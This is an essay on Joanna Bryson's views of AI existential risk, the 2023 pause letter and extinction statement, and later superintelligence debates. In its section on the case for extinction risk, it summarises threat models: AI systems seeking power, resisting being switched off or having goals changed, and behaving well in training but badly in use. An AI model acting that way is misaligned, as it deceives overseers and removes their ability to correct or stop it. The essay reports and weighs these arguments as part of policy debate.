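# Joanna Bryson on AI existential risk and the 2023 calls for a pause

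## Who is Joanna Bryson, and what was the 2023 argument about?

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist and Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university in Berlin that teaches public policy. She studies intelligence in animals, people and machines, and advises governments and international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). Bryson rejects the idea that a future superintelligent machine is the main danger from AI, and wants the companies that build AI to be held responsible for what it does. Both views are relevant to two public warnings published in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published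 a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI (the extinction statement).

### Bryson's work

Bryson came to AI from psychology. Her CV lists a first degree in behavioural science from Chicago, master's degrees in AI and in psychology from Edinburgh, and a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed in 2001 (Bryson, 2025). Her doctoral thesis, *Intelligence by design*, is about engineering "complex agents", meaning programs or robots that have to choose between goals that may conflict. Bryson wrote that all intelligence relies on search: an agent has to find its next action among a great many possible ones. An agent with limited resources is only likely to succeed if its search is already biased towards the right answer, and in an artificial agent that bias comes mostly from engineering. In the method Bryson proposed, engineers split the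 agent into modules, each with the representations it needs to learn its own job, and give one module the task of choosing what the agent does next. They then alternate between adding abilities and simplifying what they have built, so that the agent can still be maintained.

Bryson's interest in ethics grew out of the same work. In *About Joanna* (2025), on her website, she recalls noticing during her doctorate how confused people became when they treated AI as human, and writing her first paper on AI ethics, "Just Another Artifact", in 1998. She taught computer science at the University of Bath from 2002 and founded its AI research group. While there, she co-wrote the British *Principles of Robotics* (2011), which she describes as the first national-level AI ethics policy. In 2017 she published a paper in *Science* with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan, which found that software that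 learns the meanings of words from ordinary text also picks up human-like biases. The following year, Google announced that it had corrected one of these biases in its translation service, and used the paper's example.

Bryson moved to Berlin in February 2020. When the Hertie School (2020) announced her appointment, she said that governance had become so central to the field's further development that it needed a comprehensive approach. That year Germany nominated her as one of its nine experts for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, where she co-chaired a subcommittee on AI governance. Her CV also lists advice or testimony to the United Nations, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the European Parliament and groups of British parliamentarians, and a seminar for American bank regulators called "Regulating AI to Be Regulatable". Google put her on an external advisory council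 but closed it in April 2019, a week after announcing it, following an outcry over what Bryson drily calls "the excessive diversity of its membership".

Her recent work takes the same position. Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) summarises her chapter for a NATO book series, in which she argues that people can and must exercise meaningful oversight of AI systems. The theme of her September 2026 talk, Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, was that AI systems express capital and existing human culture, not personality.

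### The case for extinction risk

The people behind the 2023 warnings started from different assumptions and used their own terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bryson uses the word more broadly and applies it to human culture too. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability when intelligent systems improve the means of making intelligence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

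One careful statement of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six steps, the first five of them predictions for the years up to 2070. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible, and affordable, to build AI systems that are very capable and that pursue goals by making and carrying out plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
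3. Building systems of this kind that are aligned turns out to be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to put to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people, with serious effects.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

According to step 4, an AI system could seek power even if nobody designed it to. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them. Step 3 explains why developers might not notice in time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises in simpler terms, adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system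 could behave well in training and badly in use.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. If each of the six steps were 60% likely, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain would be just under 5% (0.6 to the sixth power), so a person can find every step more likely than not and still think the catastrophe improbable. One very unlikely step would also bring the total close to zero. The chain requires AI systems that together are capable enough to overpower humanity, but it does not require an intelligence explosion or a single machine that beats people at everything, which matters for a critic of superintelligence. Permanent loss of control would satisfy step 6 even if not everyone died.

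### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not agree on one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Other AI research could continue, and the signatories wanted more effort to go into making existing systems accurate, transparent and safe.

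The signatories raise four questions in the letter, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. The first two are fairly familiar social harms, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The first footnote is similarly mixed. It cites Bostrom and Carlsmith, but also *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the risks of ever-larger language models. Within days, four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

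Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Then came a list of demands for policymakers, which got much less attention than the pause:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to help people tell real material from synthetic
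- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

Most of these resemble the ordinary regulation of products and industries, and liability is a form of the accountability that Bryson asks for. The pause was the unusual part and also the vaguest. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories did not define how "powerful" a model was or explain how anyone would verify that a laboratory had stopped.

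The letter had just over 1,100 signatures on 29 March by Kahn's count, more than 1,800 two days later according to Reuters, and 27,565 by 5 May. The total had passed 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Growth then nearly stopped, and the institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026. Prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few researchers at Google DeepMind also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies a pause would have affected most, are not on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

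### The extinction statement

All three of those heads signed the second warning, a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to any company or government, no deadline and no account of how extinction would come about.

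The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. Signing such a short statement committed the head of a laboratory to rather little, which may be part of why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign.

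More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun of Meta. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. Russell signed again, and Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben joined. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had to address immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use as well as the risk to human existence. Goudarzi asked why people with such grave fears about a technology would go on releasing and improving it.

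### The camps of 2023

The organisers, and signatories such as Russell, feared that people would lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and wanted to slow development before that happened. Their critics disagreed with them for opposite reasons. Some were concerned with present dangers. Bender wrote that the risks had never been about "too powerful A.I." but about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information supply and the environment. Narayanan, Bryson's co-author on the 2017 bias paper, thought that the pause letter fed the hype about AI and suspected that it would benefit the companies its signatories hoped to regulate. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) called this camp the "reformers" and listed its concerns, including racist policing and software that marks down women's résumés. A third camp opposed any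 slowdown. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto in which slowing AI "will cost human lives" and so amounts to murder, and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it. Many people did not fit neatly into any of these camps. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea", mainly because he saw useful applications in health and education and did not trust governments to halt technologies they did not understand. Wozniak, who signed the pause letter, later asked for rules that hold human beings responsible for the harm their systems do.

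### What followed

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Six months later, the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised it as the institute's executive director, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, accelerated.

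Governments did begin to act in 2023. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, though Aguirre dismissed these commitments as "not nearly up to the task", and the US Congress held hearings. President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate. In early 2024 the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act.

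It is hard to establish how much of this the letter caused. Axios credited it with making deep fears about AI normal to express, which seems fair. But the EU had already published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and Bryson discussed it on a panel in Brussels the next day. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the people who wrote the letter had hurt their cause by implying that only they cared about humanity. In 2024, Aguirre himself still saw "little-to-no legal liability" for companies when people used their systems to do harm, a year after the letter had asked for it.

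Calls for a pause continued after the 2023 letter. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, whose spokesman in 2023 had said only that debate was helpful, itself raised the prospect of a pause. Its stated worry was "recursive self-improvement", another name for the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people lose control of the process. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) was skeptical, noting that after three years of more widespread and more capable AI, humanity was still here and American unemployment was 4.3%.

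## Why does Bryson reject the idea of a coming superintelligence?

Bryson does not think that superintelligence is impossible. She thinks that it is already here, in the form of human culture, and that people who expect it to arrive one day as a machine have misunderstood what intelligence is. She made this case in a blog post on the intelligence explosion in December 2013 and in a statement to British parliamentarians in 2018. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, repeats the original claim in a sentence: superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. (The oldest known writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and 10,000 years is nearer the age of farming, but nothing in the argument hangs on the date.)

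### What thinking costs

Bryson told the parliamentarians that intelligence is "the transformation of perception to action", meaning the capacity to recognise an opportunity or a problem and deal with it. Her longer BBVA OpenMind essay, *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*, similarly defines intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, when doing nothing would be worse. By this definition, a plant that turns towards the light is intelligent, and so is a thermostat. The definition does not include consciousness, ambition or any likeness to people, so it gives no reason to expect a machine to acquire them as it becomes more intelligent.

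Intelligence requires computation, because an agent has to turn what it perceives into what it does. Computation is a physical process that takes time, energy and space. Bryson thinks that people confuse it with mathematics, which takes none of these, and that this confusion may be why they expect AI to be "pure, ethical, omniscient, and eternal".

Searching for a good plan takes time, space and energy. An agent with 100 possible actions has 100² = 10,000 two-step plans, because any first action can be followed by any second one. In general, the number of plans is the number of options raised to the power of the number of steps. Three steps give a million plans, five give ten billion, and ten give 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would get through the five-step plans in ten seconds, but would need about 3,000 years for the ten-step ones. A computer a million times faster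 could look only three steps further in the same time. Splitting the search among many processors saves time, but it saves no energy and takes up more space. Bryson concluded that "omniscience is not a real threat" and that no one algorithm can solve all of AI.

The arithmetic is right, and it does rule out omniscience. But people face the same 10²⁰ plans and can still organise a holiday. They never consider most of their options, because their search has the bias towards good answers that Bryson described in her doctoral thesis. Suppose a planner has learned that only five of the 100 actions are worth considering at each step. That leaves 5¹⁰ ten-step plans, just under ten million, which the same computer can check in a hundredth of a second. A superintelligence would need a better shortlist than a person's, and the mathematics doesn't show that a person's shortlist is the best possible.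 In *Living with AGI*, Bryson (2018) also points to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern at all, unlike the real world, which has many.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal held back the growth of the human brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI admits that computers are still far less energy-efficient than brains, which supports Bryson's point about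 the physical resources that computing needs, but a rich company can pay for those resources even if they are expensive.

### Has the explosion already happened?

Bryson accepts part of the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Living with AGI* she separated four meanings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One was little more than an insult to AI researchers who had supposedly worked on the wrong problems. She rejected outright the idea of a master algorithm that would make its owner omniscient, and the idea that machines become more human as they become more intelligent. The fourth was that a system which learns how to learn will compound its gains and grow exponentially. "Here the mathematical logic is sound," Bryson wrote. But she objected that people "over anthropomorphise it and shunt it into the future", and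 argued that "Superintelligence describes human culture perfectly."

Her account of how culture does this starts from how much work search takes. Many searchers working at once can explore far more possibilities than one, provided that they can divide up the problem, recognise a solution and pass it on. Language lets people do this far better than other apes can, which is why Bryson called it "the first AI", and writing lets them do it across generations. Better knowledge then produces more people, who are healthier, better educated and better equipped, and so search faster still. Nobody designed the result or controls it. Human beings now outweigh all wild land mammals, and global warming and the loss of species are unintended side effects.

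Bostrom had already rejected this use of the word in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he denies that corporations or the scientific community are superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not integrated enough to count as "intellects", and in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

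This is partly a disagreement about a word, but some differences between software and human culture matter whatever the word means. Anyone with the hardware can copy software at almost no cost, and Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Culture took thousands of years to develop, and it depends on people, who need sleep and can refuse orders. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the 1964 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion as a loop in which machines design better machines, with no step that needs a human.

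The precedent of culture is not very reassuring either. Bryson argues in the BBVA essay that even if AI did compete with people by natural selection, there would be no real reason to expect it to wipe them out, because people have not wiped out the many species, mostly microbes, on which they directly depend. But she also told the parliamentarians that very few large mammals survive except those that people eat or play with. Dependence protected the microbes, and AI systems' current dependence on people for chips, electricity and repairs would protect people only while it lasted. The philosopher Neil Levy is more hopeful. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, he uses the same idea of accumulating culture to argue that an explosion in machine intelligence is, depending on the definition, either less likely than many researchers believe or likely to take a form that does not threaten people.

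The current question is how much AI research machines can do themselves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether doubling the total research effort more than doubles the quality of AI software. If it does, each round of improvement can come faster than the last; otherwise, progress slows. They also consider whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or the time it takes to train each new system could slow progress. The physical constraints Bryson raises matter more here than they do against superintelligence in general, since they could determine whether an intelligence explosion takes months or decades. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported in September that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that automated AI research could cause one.

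### Apes, mothers and libraries

Bryson put her point about motives this way in 2018: "We aren't going to build apes." She meant that nobody will gather every human ability into one system and then give it the drives of an ape. The wish to dominate a group, or to be accepted by it, comes from the evolutionary history of social animals, and software has no such history. Bryson does call AI superhuman. She told the parliamentarians that it already surpassed natural intelligence "in every regard", and in the BBVA essay she observed that machines which beat people at chess and lip-reading had shown no ambition. She finds one of the standard examples in the superintelligence literature ludicrous: a chess-playing robot that learns to shoot whoever switches it off at night. She objects that no one has ever written a chess program that can fire a gun, or one that represents any resource beyond the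 board, except perhaps time.

Bostrom agrees with Bryson that an AI need not share an ape's interest in status. He warned in 2003 that treating superintelligence as human was a rich source of misconceptions, and that artificial minds need not have human motives. He worried about a machine with no interest in status, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. MIRI likewise expects superintelligent AI to pursue goals because companies train systems to finish long tasks. A system that keeps finding ways round obstacles until it has solved a long problem is already behaving as though it had a goal.

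This reply seems right but incomplete. Bryson rules out one source of dangerous goals without addressing training, but showing that training will produce bad goals, or that people will fail to correct them, requires a further argument. Her chess example is also dated. Engineers decided what a chess program would represent, but a language model picks up facts about guns and off switches from its training text without anyone choosing each item. People still decide to connect the model to a bank account or a weapon, and Bryson counts that as a design choice for which people are responsible.

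Bryson prefers to compare AI to a library. *Sense of sentience* (Bryson, 2025), an open letter to someone who had written to her about "their" AI, describes a chatbot as a tiny interface onto "an animated version of a giant library of human culture". She had used the same comparison against Hinton in June 2024. Hinton had likened a future AGI to a mother and humanity to her child: the mother mostly has the upper hand, but evolution has made her care when the baby cries. Bryson, who called him "a genius of machine learning, not governance", objected that he was treating AGI as "a unitary other". She wrote that if anyone were foolish enough to give a machine legal personality (rights and duties in its own name) or let it act ungoverned, it would be more like a city or a corporation. People have governed those for millennia, though they sometimes get it wrong, as in her example of Russia. Hinton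 has kept to his view, and Zhao's interview with him from December 2025 is titled *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

The library comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions, but it is a poor fit for an agent that sends emails and spends money. For agents, Bryson would have to rely on the comparison with a city or a corporation, which has a weak point. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises Hinton's point that many copies of an AI system can share what they learn instantly, which a company's staff cannot do. Staff also disagree, leak documents and resign, and governments rely on this when they police companies. A million copies of one model might do none of these things, and would come much closer than any company to Bostrom's idea of an integrated intellect.

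### Was progress at Go steady or explosive?

Bostrom spoke straight after Bryson at the 2018 event. By her account, he cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a clear case of "exponential exponential" growth and as proof that AI could overcome the search costs she had just described. In a reply she published afterwards, Bryson wrote that the computer scientist Ed Felten and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had both shown graphs on which Go programs improved in a straight line, so anyone could have predicted the victory to within a few months. People were surprised, she argued, because they had ignored the steady progress until it passed the human level. She added that people designed games like chess and Go to be fun for people, and that the same techniques might not cope with search spaces that nobody had designed that way.

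MIRI gives a different account, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games.

Both accounts can be true. The gap between the weakest and the strongest professional is small compared with the whole range of skill, so a program that improves at a constant rate will cross it quickly. The same progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess and a common one in Go, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a program starts even with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points a year, its odds of winning will be 10 to 1 after one year and 100 to 1 after two, so they grow exponentially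 while its rating rises in a straight line. If Felten and Brundage used ratings of this kind, Bryson and Bostrom may have been describing the same progress.

Bryson was right that the result was predictable, which helps anyone planning for the next one, but it was still a victory. AlphaGo Zero also fits poorly with another of her claims. She attributed AI's gains largely to people having become good at "uploading the computation we've already done" into machines, but AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

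### The Magic 8 Ball in 2026

In May 2023 Bryson wrote that large language models "are and will always be by nature Magic 8 Balls", a toy that answers any question with a random stock phrase. She argued that they produce sensible text only when the prompt gives them enough context, as when a user asks for a summary or for the common answer to a very common question. Asking them open-ended questions, she wrote, was an "abuse of intelligent technology". She suspected some companies of promoting the opposite idea to interfere with regulation. In the BBVA essay, she attributed much of AI's recent growth to mining discoveries that people and nature had already made, and she expected this strategy to "soon plateau" once machines reached the same boundary of knowledge as people.

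Recent results in mathematics count against both claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. A disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shape of four-dimensional spaces, followed on 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model produced the disproof and Lean confirmed the main result. Neither problem had a common answer that a model could repeat.

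A third result concerns how long a search must take. Also in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding a way to make a long logical formula true. The number of candidate answers doubles with every variable, and most experts believed that the running time had to grow exponentially too, but the proofs showed that it does not. The new method may still be slow on large puzzles, but the number of possible plans is a poor guide to how long it takes to find a good one.

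The gains extend beyond mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

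Other tests from the same month fit Bryson's view better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is roughly what one would expect from a machine that mines a library. They had some successes, such as when two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

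Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the team required correct answers across all repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. The team built the set from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it was harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from visual perception.

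As a statement about what language models are "by nature" and "will always be", the Magic 8 Ball claim is false, because a toy that answers at random does not score 96% or settle conjectures. In *AI, Corporate Responsibility & Democratic Legitimacy*, a question session at a software conference in 2025, Bryson puts the point more moderately, describing current systems as powerful tools rather than autonomous intelligences. Earlier that year she had advised users to treat the output of generative AI as predictions that somebody has to test, and this advice holds up well. Mathematics may be the best illustration, since Lean can test a proof automatically. In her account of culture, a shared search works when the searchers can recognise a solution once they have found it. A proof-checker makes this easy, but no program can reliably check for Epoch's researchers whether a report has picked out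 the right findings. That would help explain how models can settle famous conjectures and still do mediocre office work.

The prediction of a plateau has failed in mathematics, and the argument from the difficulty of search now looks weaker as a practical limit on machines. The impossibility of omniscience is unaffected. The claim about motives also stands, because a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is no evidence either way about whether the system that produced it wants anything. Bryson's view of AI as a continuation of human culture survives too, partly because it concerns AI's effects on society more than its abilities. In August 2026, Bryson (2026), in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, cited a European Central Bank researcher who is studying whether generative AI is discontinuous with the internet, and wrote that there was no evidence so far that it is.

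## How did Bryson respond to the 2023 warnings, and do such warnings distract from present harms?

Bryson seems never to have published a response that named the pause letter or the extinction statement, although her CV lists about thirty interviews, quotations and mentions in the press between the pause letter and the end of 2023. Her recorded remarks from those months are about the ideas behind the two warnings. She thought people could turn AI into a terrible weapon and had a duty to keep it under control. But she did not regard its misuse as an existential threat, and she suspected some of the talk about thinking machines was meant to keep regulators busy.

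### What Bryson said in 2023

Bryson made her harshest remark in the May 2023 post that compared language models to Magic 8 Balls. She asked how anyone could have presented them as anything else, and saw only two explanations. Either technologists were "ignorant enough to blindly pursue AGI", or companies and individuals were "intentionally interfering with real AI regulation". She seems to have meant laws like the EU's AI Act. *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (Bryson, 2024) discusses what EU law adds to digital ethics, and Bryson released the draft early because of the last-minute debate about the Act.

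Ignorance and sabotage do not explain every warning. Hinton and Bengio understand neural networks as well as anyone, and Hinton left Google that same month to talk freely about the dangers. In a later interview, recorded on 26 September, Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson said that people who worked with Elon Musk had told her he really was afraid of AI. She thought others wanted power or immortality so badly that they might not know whether they believed in such machines or were just trying to make them real. She still thought that some people "are or were just trying to distract regulators", and that the way companies released generative AI had to do with the EU's efforts to finish the AI Act, but she added that she might be "overly paranoid".

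The timing is weak evidence for this. Thirty-two months passed between the draft Act and agreement on its final text in December 2023, so almost any product released in that time would have coincided with some stage of the legislative process.

On 28 May, two days before the extinction statement, the Portuguese newspaper *Público* ran an interview with Bryson under a headline quoting her, in Portuguese, as saying that "we have found a way to frighten people with artificial intelligence". She made her clearest comment on extinction a month later, in *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (Boyle, 2023), an article for the news agency AFP that went through the main disaster scenarios. One scenario drew on an experiment in which scientists adjusted a drug-discovery AI to search for harmful molecules and got 40,000 potentially poisonous ones in less than six hours. Bryson told Boyle she could imagine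 someone working out how to spread a poison like anthrax more quickly. "But it's not an existential threat," she said. "It's just a horrible, awful weapon."

Bryson is right about anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people, so an attacker has to expose each victim. But a contagious virus can spread from the first people infected. Boyle's article mentioned new viruses as well as toxins, and the extinction statement named pandemics alongside AI, so Bryson answered only the easier half of the scenario.

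She did want governments to act. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on Artificial Intelligence in international media* (2023) reports her view that AI could be a powerful weapon and that people should monitor and regulate it. According to Hertie School, when the Financial Times asked her in December about the danger once AI overtakes human knowledge, she replied that it was basically our job to have "machinery that we can keep control of". Most alignment researchers would agree, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep control of systems more capable than people. Bryson treats control as an obligation that developers can meet if governments make them.

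### The dangers on Bryson's own list

Bryson is at least as alarmed about politics as many of the signatories are about AI. When the website Gizmodo asked experts in 2022 to name the most dangerous emerging technology, she chose governance, "because it can lead to genocide". In the Carnegie Council interview, she called climate change the biggest challenge of our generation.

Bryson's September 2026 post began as an angry message on LinkedIn. She wrote that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, but that the United States would hold congressional elections in November, which the president would win, lose or steal. She accused him of backing Russia against Ukraine and of putting American weapons out of reach of allies. Six months after that, the EU's one remaining significant military power would hold an election. She also listed the sustainability crisis, several genocides already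 under way, and inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate corporations. She wrote that "AI" was "not a good name for our problems", most of which she saw as problems of governance.

Six months is a short horizon compared with Carlsmith's estimate, which ran to 2070, and someone who accepts that estimate can easily agree that nothing will "launch" by next spring. Bryson's point about inequality also supports the other side. If governments are too weak to regulate corporations, they are probably too weak to stop one from building something dangerous, which is a reason to worry more about what corporations are building.

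### How a warning could do harm

Critics of the 2023 warnings did not just think them mistaken. They thought that the warnings made things worse, through a chain of cause and effect:

1. Warnings about future machines draw public and political attention away from the harm that AI does now.
2. The companies building those machines gain standing as the experts whom governments have to consult.
3. Rules for AI already in use arrive later, or turn out weaker, than they otherwise would have.

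In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*, an interview from 3 April 2023, Urs Gasser, an expert on technology governance in Munich, was concerned that the pause letter consumed a lot of attention. He proposed comprehensive risk management and a technical inspection agency for AI instead. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres complained that the signatories had written nothing about social justice or the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done, and cited reports of poverty-level wages for Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT. Torres also blamed believers in AGI for the race they now feared, saying that they had advertised AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, and companies had started trying to build it.

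Bryson's remarks are mostly about the second and third steps. In the Carnegie Council interview, she said some people had tried to stall regulation in a related way, by proposing a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists would write reports about a newly discovered phenomenon and politicians would have no obligation to act for decades. She objected that people engineer AI, so nobody has to wait for science to discover what it is. She preferred a comparison to nuclear power, which Sam Altman had also made. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson argued that a global AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency should be set up soon. Talk of grave danger does not always lead people away from regulation, since it led Altman and Bryson to support much the same institution.

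People in the industry have used the distraction argument too. In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction", according to Fortune (2023). He thought people should discuss more practical matters such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. The following May, in The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024), Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the industry was playing down existential risk and that this was delaying the strict rules the world needed. If a company can gain both from talking about extinction and from dismissing it, its public position on extinction is poor evidence of its motives, and the changes it asks legislators to make are much better evidence.

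### The signatories' replies

Signatories and their allies answered the distraction argument in general terms, and none of the replies below was addressed to Bryson.

One reply is that the pause letter also called for liability for harm and new regulators. The Future of Life Institute published a separate paper of policy recommendations on 12 April. Stuart Russell wanted harsher penalties than most critics of the letter had proposed. Fortune (2023) reported from a festival in September that he wanted governments to take any system that broke the rules off the market immediately and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue, which he said "puts the existential risk on the company".

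Yoshua Bengio explained why he signed the pause letter in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, published soon after he signed. He wrote that ever more powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he saw as a danger to democracy, global security and markets. He thought the likely danger was what people would do with these systems, either with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. He distanced himself from much "longtermist" writing, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Harm to people alive today was more tangible, he wrote, and nobody should put it aside. He wanted to weigh every risk, near or distant, by its size and probability. Bryson could have written much of this. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted to its critics that not all signatories agreed with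 it "a hundred percent", and Bengio's post shows how far the disagreement went.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement although he did not believe AI would cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and that he had read the statement that way. The press coverage surprised him, because the New York Times announced that AI posed a "risk of extinction" and the BBC and others ran similar headlines. This supports the critics on one point, since even a signatory with moderate views lent his name to a story about human extinction.

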